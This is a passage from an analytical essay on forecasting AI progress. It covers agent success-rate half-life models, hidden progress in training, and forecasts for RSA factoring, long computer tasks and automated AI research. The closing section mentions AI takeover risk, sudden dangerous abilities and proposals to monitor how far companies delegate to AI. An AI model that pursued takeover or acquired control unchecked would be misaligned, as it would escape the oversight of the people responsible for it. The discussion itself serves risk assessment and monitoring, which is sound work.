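For long tasks, the threshold may depend on how often a system makes mistakes it can't recover from. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

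S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 25% of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

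The threshold therefore depends on how reliable the agent has to be. An agent with half-life h succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), which is about a third of the half-life for 80% reliability, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. If the half-life doubles every seven months, as it did in the data Ord used, agents reach 99% reliability on a given task about four years after they reach 50%. If it doubles every four months, the gap is about two years.

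METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while Ord's formula predicts about three times. The models were therefore less reliable on short tasks than the formula implies. People didn't fit the formula either. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, but a constant failure rate would give about 0.4% for the 12-hour tasks.

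In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after a new analysis of METR's data. It added a shape parameter κ to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

A κ of 1 gives the constant rate. Below 1, the failure rate seems to decline as the task goes on. Ord reports values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a half-life of one hour, the formula gives these success rates:

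| Length of task | Constant rate (κ = 1) | AI agents (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. With a half-life of one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant failure rate and about 3 seconds with a κ of 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's new one and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain, although much useful work requires such reliability.

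A failure rate may also appear to decline only because easy and hard tasks are averaged together. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of five hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes. Within each task, the agent's failure rate stays constant. Its average success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks and 29% on four-hour tasks, far above the 6% that a single constant rate would give. The agent fails almost all the hard four-hour tasks, so nearly all its successes at that length are on easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

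Zhao proves that no curve of success against task length can settle the matter, because different mixtures of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task can help. In the example above, an agent has a 39% chance of succeeding twice in a row on a one-hour task, the same as its chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task. Zhao shows that these chances are equal for any mixture of constant failure rates, as long as the mixture is the same at every task length. If the failure rate declines within each task, two successes in a row are as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long, and if the rate rises, on a task less than twice as long.

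We can test the idea of sharp thresholds by finding the length of a single task that is as hard as succeeding twice at the original task. If every task were either always or never within an agent's ability, succeeding twice would be no harder than succeeding once, so the matching task would be as long as the original. With constant failure rates, it would be twice as long. In Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data, the median for the strongest models fell between the two, at about 1.3 times as long in METR's original release and 1.4 times in the later one.

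Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly declined within tasks. For the five strongest models in the original release, the estimates suggested a rising rate, as would happen if errors accumulated. For the later release, this result disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The result would also be misleading if runs of the same task tended to succeed or fail together for an unrelated reason, such as a faulty server. Even a real rise could mean only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Researchers could test this by repeatedly giving agents the same task, cut off at different points.

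### Progress that stays hidden until late

With some skills, a learner gets no sign that it is close to succeeding. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied the odd-or-even puzzle that Michaud and colleagues later used. The learner sees n bits and must work out whether the bits at k secret positions contain an odd or even number of ones. With 50 bits and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and a learner that has found only two of the three does no better than chance.

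Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on small versions of the puzzle. Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for most of training and then shot up to 100%. The number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k.

In a million trials, no network succeeded almost immediately, as a few should have if the networks were searching at random until they got lucky. Barak and colleagues found that each training step, on average, changed the connections to the secret positions slightly more than the others. These changes added up long before they affected accuracy, which the researchers could see by tracking the largest change in any of the network's connections since the start of training. For one simplified kind of network, they proved that almost all of the training time passes while the error is still at least 49%.

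The puzzle can also become practically impossible. When the answers contain some noise, a common class of learning methods needs at least about n^k steps. For 50 bits, that is 125,000 steps with three secret positions and about 10¹⁷ with ten. Computer scientists believe that no method avoids this kind of growth if even a few of the answers are wrong, and cryptographers have built several schemes on that belief. But if all the answers are correct, ordinary algebra finds the secret positions quickly. Whether the puzzle is trivial, slow and then sudden, or practically impossible therefore depends on k, the noise and the method, rather than on the learner's general ability.

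More recent experiments show similar behaviour in other settings. According to *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually learned "quiet" internal features before they suddenly mastered an entire task. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long plateaus and abrupt jumps when researchers used reinforcement learning to teach language models to solve programming puzzles and simulate bouncing balls. The pattern appeared in two model families, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. But the score counted only programs that passed every test, which may have made the jumps look sharper.

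*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation for plateaus in reinforcement learning on a mixture of short and long tasks. A model masters the short tasks first. On the next length up, it almost never produces a fully correct solution, and the few rewards it gets come mostly from lucky guesses, which teach it nothing useful. Once it begins to produce fully correct solutions, it improves rapidly, then reaches another plateau at the next length. This would explain why a score of zero is a poor measure of how close a model is to succeeding, and it suggests tracking results on slightly easier versions of a task for warning that success is near.

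It is much less clear how far these results extend to large models and open problems. Barak and colleagues worked with deliberately simple networks, and two of their designs showed no plateau. They also found training times grew faster than expected on larger puzzles. They leave open how often real tasks, such as writing programs, contain hidden searches of this kind.

### The circularity objection

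The main weakness of any threshold theory is that it can explain every outcome afterwards. If AI proves the Riemann hypothesis before it can load a washing machine, a supporter can say that the proof had a lower threshold, and could have said the opposite if the order had been reversed. The theory can predict something about a task only if we can estimate the task's threshold before AI succeeds at it.

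Adding more abilities to the theory makes the problem worse. When a task takes longer than expected, a supporter can always say that it needed a second ability that was growing slowly, or, when a task is solved early, that there may have been a new method. With 100 tasks and 100 freely chosen thresholds, the worked model can match any sequence of dates exactly.

The published accounts share this difficulty to varying degrees. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that researchers have to discover quanta after training, and that the units they find often don't correspond to skills a person would recognize. It also objects that the theory treats skills as independent, though some skills clearly build on others. Epoch's index avoids part of the problem because researchers can estimate a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of past models, then use it to predict the scores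 of new ones. But if every model has scored zero on a benchmark, researchers can conclude only that its difficulty is high, and these are the tasks for which forecasters most need a threshold.

*Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was new, argued that a small gain in ability can make an unachievable task straightforward. It made the testable prediction that AI would master tasks in order of difficulty, with complex and novel tasks that need several layers of planning perhaps coming last. In 2026, AI proved long-standing conjectures while it still struggled with office errands. The idea of thresholds survives, but the paper's measure of difficulty put the tasks in the wrong order.

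### Difficulty fixed in advance

To make the theory testable, researchers would need to measure a task's difficulty before any AI system can do it, without using AI results on that task. Several measures could serve:

| Measure of difficulty | How to fix it in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time a skilled person needs | Time people doing the task | Models fail many tasks that people finish quickly |
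| How rarely the necessary skills appear in training text | Count the examples | Developers rarely publish their data, and somebody has to list the skills |
| Number of skills the task combines | Build tasks from one, two, four or eight listed skills | The skills may differ in difficulty or depend on one another |
| Work that the best known method needs | Calculate it, as cryptographers do | Somebody may find a better method |
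| Data, computation and feedback needed to learn the task | Estimate them from the human brain and the available data, as Erdil suggests | The estimates are rough and give an order more readily than a date |

The cleanest test of Arora and Goyal's theory would vary the number of skills a task combines, because researchers can change that number while keeping the subject the same. If the theory is right, a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, should combine four skills at least as well as the smaller model combined two. If it did clearly worse, at least one of the theory's assumptions would be wrong.

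To test the measure on real tasks, researchers could choose 100 that no current system can do, score each one, and publish the expected order. They would also have to state at the start how many abilities they assume and which of them each task needs. As AI systems master the tasks, anyone could compare pairs and check whether the measure correctly predicted which one AI managed first. A useless measure would be right for about half the pairs, so a good one should do much better than that, and should also beat simple alternatives such as how long the task takes a person.

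The same list would test the explanation for bursts. If the measure puts 30 of the 100 tasks close together and all 30 need the same ability, AI systems should become able to do them at about the same time. If those dates are years apart, crowded thresholds don't explain bursts in that set of tasks, even if the theory describes the average well.

Researchers could get a first answer without waiting years by taking tasks that every model failed at the end of 2025, ranking their difficulty by a fixed rule, and comparing that ranking with the order in which models solved them in 2026. The rule would have to be mechanical, because people who already know which tasks AI mastered in 2026 would find it hard to rate their difficulty fairly. If models solve a task earlier than predicted because somebody found a better algorithm, that should count as a miss, unless the forecast gave a probability for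 that discovery beforehand.

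## How each view changes a forecast

Nobody can yet reliably measure how hard a task is for AI before AI succeeds at it, so forecasters must choose which evidence to trust. That choice matters more for some tasks than for others. Three examples of unsolved tasks are breaking 2,048-bit RSA on ordinary computers, fully completing long computer tasks, and finishing a research project of several months without human help.

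### Breaking 2,048-bit RSA

AI is already helping people factor larger numbers. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor an 896-bit challenge number. The previous record, 862 bits, had lasted 16 days. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found two cheaper attacks on old 1,024-bit keys. Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure.

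The number field sieve is the best known general factoring method. By its standard running-time formula, the 896-bit number was about 2.6 times as hard to factor as the 862-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times as hard as the 896-bit one. Reaching 2,048 bits would take about 26 more steps, each 2.6 times as hard as the last. At 16 days a step, that would take just over a year, but only if somebody could multiply the available computation by 35 billion in that time. If computation grew tenfold every year instead, the known method would need more than ten years.

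A new method could make this calculation irrelevant. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* (2026) cites rumours, reported by *Nature*, that AI companies had found a way to factor numbers in polynomial time. It points out that even a real polynomial-time method might be too slow to be useful. If the method took n¹⁰ steps for an n-bit number, a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 41 million years to factor a 2,048-bit number.

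| View | Evidence to use | Effect on the expected date | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even progress | Factoring records and the cost of known methods | Later | Records at 1,024 bits and beyond, at steadily falling cost |
| Uneven progress | Answers are easy to check, but a half-finished method earns no reward | Earlier than for work that is hard to check | Faster methods for related problems |
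| Quick succession | AI's attack on HAWK and its unexpected proofs | Earlier | Any new method that beats the number field sieve |
| Limits in principle | Decades of searching without a fast method | Much later, or never | A method whose cost grows far more slowly, even if it is useless at real key sizes |

A forecaster should therefore estimate separately whether somebody will find a new method and whether it will work at 2,048 bits. Past progress is of little use for the first estimate because it has varied so widely between classes of algorithm. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a study of many such classes over several decades. On very large problems, close to half the classes barely became more efficient, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

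### Completing long computer tasks

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will fully complete 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. The best reported score rose from 20.6% in June 2026 to 41.7% in September, although Anthropic changed the tasks and grading for the later test. If the two scores are comparable, the odds of success grew 2.8-fold in three months, and at that pace the score would reach 90% around May 2027. If the changes to the test account for half of that growth on a logarithmic scale, the date would be around the end of 2027.

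The remaining failures probably differ more than this extrapolation assumes. Each task has about 27 checks. If errors were spread evenly across them, a system that completed 41.7% of tasks would pass about 97% of the checks. Claude Fable 5.1 earned only 77.9% in partial credit, so its failures seem to be concentrated in certain tasks. If so, the last tenth could take much longer than the trend suggests.

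| View | Evidence to use | Effect on the expected date | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even progress | The rise in scores across many benchmarks | Earlier, roughly in line with the trend | Steady gains on an unchanged set of tasks |
| Uneven progress | Forgotten requirements, missed messages and clustered failures | Later | Partial credit rises while full completion stalls |
| Quick succession | High partial credit, and the rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3 | Earlier | One new model completes most of the longest tasks |
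| Limits in principle | People already do these tasks | No change | None |

### Finishing a research project alone

A three-month project takes a person about 500 working hours. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Five doublings at four months each would bring the horizon to about 500 hours around the end of 2027.

The rough estimates from OpenAI's internal records give a much later date. They put the 50% horizon at 2.2 hours in October 2026, with a doubling time of five months, so it would reach 500 hours in early 2030. At 80% reliability, the horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, and the same calculation gives a date in the late 2040s. That date is based on a small change in an uncertain estimate, but it shows how much a forecast depends on the kind of work and the reliability required.

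Even within software, a forecast can depend on the level of reliability required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% reliability horizon of years to decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For the same tasks, it forecast a 90% reliability horizon closer to hours or days.

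| View | Evidence to use | Effect on the expected date | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even progress | Time horizons in software and research | Earlier | Horizons of days, then weeks, on real work |
| Uneven progress | Agents that did the engineering well but chose poor methods | Later | Experts accept agents' papers on new questions without knowing who wrote them |
| Quick succession | AI's rapid move from school problems to open conjectures | Earlier | An agent finishes one project of a week or more without help |
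| Limits in principle | Experiments that need a fixed amount of time or computation | No change for most projects | None |

The argument about limits has little effect on the last two forecasts, because people can already do the work.

### How the slowest task can set the date

If AI can do nine parts of a job in 2027 and the tenth in 2032, it can do the whole job in 2032. The same problem limits how much faster the job becomes in the meantime. Let f be the share of the working time that AI speeds up, and s how many times faster it makes that share. Then

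overall speedup = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a job takes ten days and AI makes nine of them ten times faster. The job then takes 1.9 days, which is 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did those nine days' work instantly, the remaining day would limit the job to ten times its original speed. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% would raise that limit to 100 times. Removing one of the bottlenecks that Mollick describes can therefore produce a lot of progress at once.

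Coey (2026) replies in *On Jaggedness* that employers can reorganise work around AI's strengths. In his model, multiplying the productivity on each task gives the job's output. Suppose a job has two tasks, and a person has a productivity of 1 on both, while AI has 4 on one and 0.25 on the other. Either working alone produces 1. If the AI does the task it is good at and the person does the other, they produce 4.

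This works only if the tasks can be separated. Coey accepts that some jobs are too messy to divide, but he argues that people designed today's jobs before AI existed and now have a strong incentive to redesign them. In the ten-day job, redesigning the work to cut the slow day to half a day would raise the maximum speedup from 10 to 20. There would still be a limit, but a forecaster who assumed the job would never change would have set it too low.

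Computing may be the slow part of AI research. Forethought says the two main obstacles to a runaway acceleration are the limited number of experiments that existing chips can run and the months it takes to train a new model. It argues that better algorithms reduce the computing that experiments and training need, so the obstacles may shrink as research advances. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR studied Anthropic's research from the inside and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check it.

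### Current forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects automation soonest. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The group calculates that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

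The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of people with strong forecasting records. The public forecasting site Metaculus asks about two kinds of general AI. None of these questions has quite the same subject:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | A company would rather fire all its human researchers and use only AI than have the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
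| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of a person, and most of the panel agrees | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
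| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics test, and learns a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI passes a harder conversation test, answers exam and programming questions, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |

Part of the spread comes from differences in definition. The institute's panel is forecasting when AI will be good enough in whichever of many occupations takes it longest, while AI Futures' earliest milestone requires this only for AI research. Metaculus's later question includes a physical task, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if the system met every other condition.

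Forecasts also depend on the assumed shape of progress. The panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, but did not expect general AI until 2050. If the length of software task AI can complete doubled only once a year after 2030, it would exceed 4,000 working years by 2050. The two medians are therefore consistent only if the trend stalls, if other kinds of work lag far behind software, or if the panel takes a long time to agree.

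In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant firing all its human programmers. One setting in the model controls whether the last coding tasks are close together in difficulty or spread over a long tail. At the model's current rate of 15 points a year on Epoch's index, AI would clear a 5-point tail in four months and a 45-point tail in three years.

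The August update also offers a simpler calculation, which assumes that u − 1 doubles at a constant rate, where u is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the speedup was 2 at the time, that u − 1 doubles every five months and that the speedup will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. For u − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would bring the date forward to about November 2027. But if the doubling time is five months and the speedup in August was only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the date would be around spring 2030.

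The choice of curve moved the November forecasts by more than a year. A straight-line projection of AI's research judgment put the replacement of human researchers in July or September 2027, and an exponential projection of staff-reported speedup put it in mid-2028. The full model, which allows AI to accelerate its own development, put it in February 2027 when the group kept only simulations that matched METR's estimate.

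Speed still matters a great deal. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Eli Lifland as saying that METR's estimate moved his median from about 2030 to 2027. The institute surveyed its panel six months before that estimate appeared, so some members may since have moved their forecasts earlier too. But the gap between 2027 and 2050 is probably too large for speed alone to explain.

### How earlier forecasts fared

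The panel's short-term forecasts were too cautious. In spring 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. The panel's date for general AI could still be right, because people can underestimate progress on software and be correct that other work will take decades. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that superforecasters' records come from near-term events and may be a poor guide to how well they forecast distant and unfamiliar ones.

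*AI 2027* initially looked too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measures they could quantify had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%. At 75%, the 21 months between the scenario's start and fully automated coding would become 28, so coding would be fully automated in mid-2027.

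The measures behind the average varied widely. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts noted that AI's speedup of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by that point, and that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. Someone on the scenario's side replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By November the speedup of research had gone from the weakest measure to the strongest. If METR is right, AI is now accelerating research by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later.

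That change surprised the forecasters. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland had already moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

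By contrast, Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI moved ten months later between December 2025 and July 2026. The December forecast was October 2027, according to jdinkla, a personal page that tracks forecasts.

The newest forecasts could also be an overreaction. Zvi thinks some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. He puts the chance of AI replacing human researchers that year somewhat below 50%. Naam points out that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. METR measured the pace of a whole company's progress and Naam measured how reliably agents finish individual tasks, so both could be right.

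### How much warning to expect

Smooth progress gives people time to prepare only if it is slow enough. Suppose testers can recognise a dangerous ability when models are 10 points short of it on Epoch's index. At 15 points a year they would have eight months' warning, and at twice that pace they would have four. Christiano made the best-known argument for continuous progress. According to Zvi, he now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

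The public gets less warning than the developer. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release. Forethought warns that if AI systems speed up their own development, dangerous abilities could appear very suddenly to the outside world, even without a jump in the technology.

People who expect AI to master hard tasks in quick succession have reason to distrust a score of zero on a test of dangerous abilities. They would want testers to use easier versions of the task, partial credit and the best available harness, and to prepare safeguards at the first sign of success. However, some of those preparations will prove unnecessary, because not every early success leads to mastery.

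If progress is uneven, a date for general AI is a poor guide to when AI will become dangerous, because some skills may become dangerous before the weakest ones catch up. In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra separates the time when AI can replace every worker from the time when it first does something disastrous. Cautious and heavily regulated industries may delay full replacement for decades, but people who want to cause harm won't wait for regulators. Coey adds that by the time AI's weakest skills match a person's, its average and best skills will be far beyond human level.

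Limits on computation can protect a specific safeguard, such as a digital signature, but that protection may fail without warning. Computing gets cheaper gradually, so the owner of a key can anticipate an attack by known methods. But a new method can make the key unsafe as soon as somebody finds it, and the finder may keep it secret. Organisations that need years to replace their encryption therefore have to start before there is any public sign that it can be broken.

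Narayanan expects progress to be continuous, but he thinks this depends partly on how well people measure it. Cotra asked what he would do if a trial found that AI could already guide random high-school students through making smallpox. He said he hoped earlier tests would show the danger growing, and he preferred to control the necessary materials first. He could imagine supporting some kind of pause if the evidence was strong and a pause would keep the ability from attackers.

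They agreed more about monitoring AI companies from the inside. Cotra suggested tracking how much AI speeds up employees and whether companies let it lead teams, approve purchases or move large sums of money. Narayanan strongly supported collecting this data and said rapid growth in such delegation would substantially change his views.
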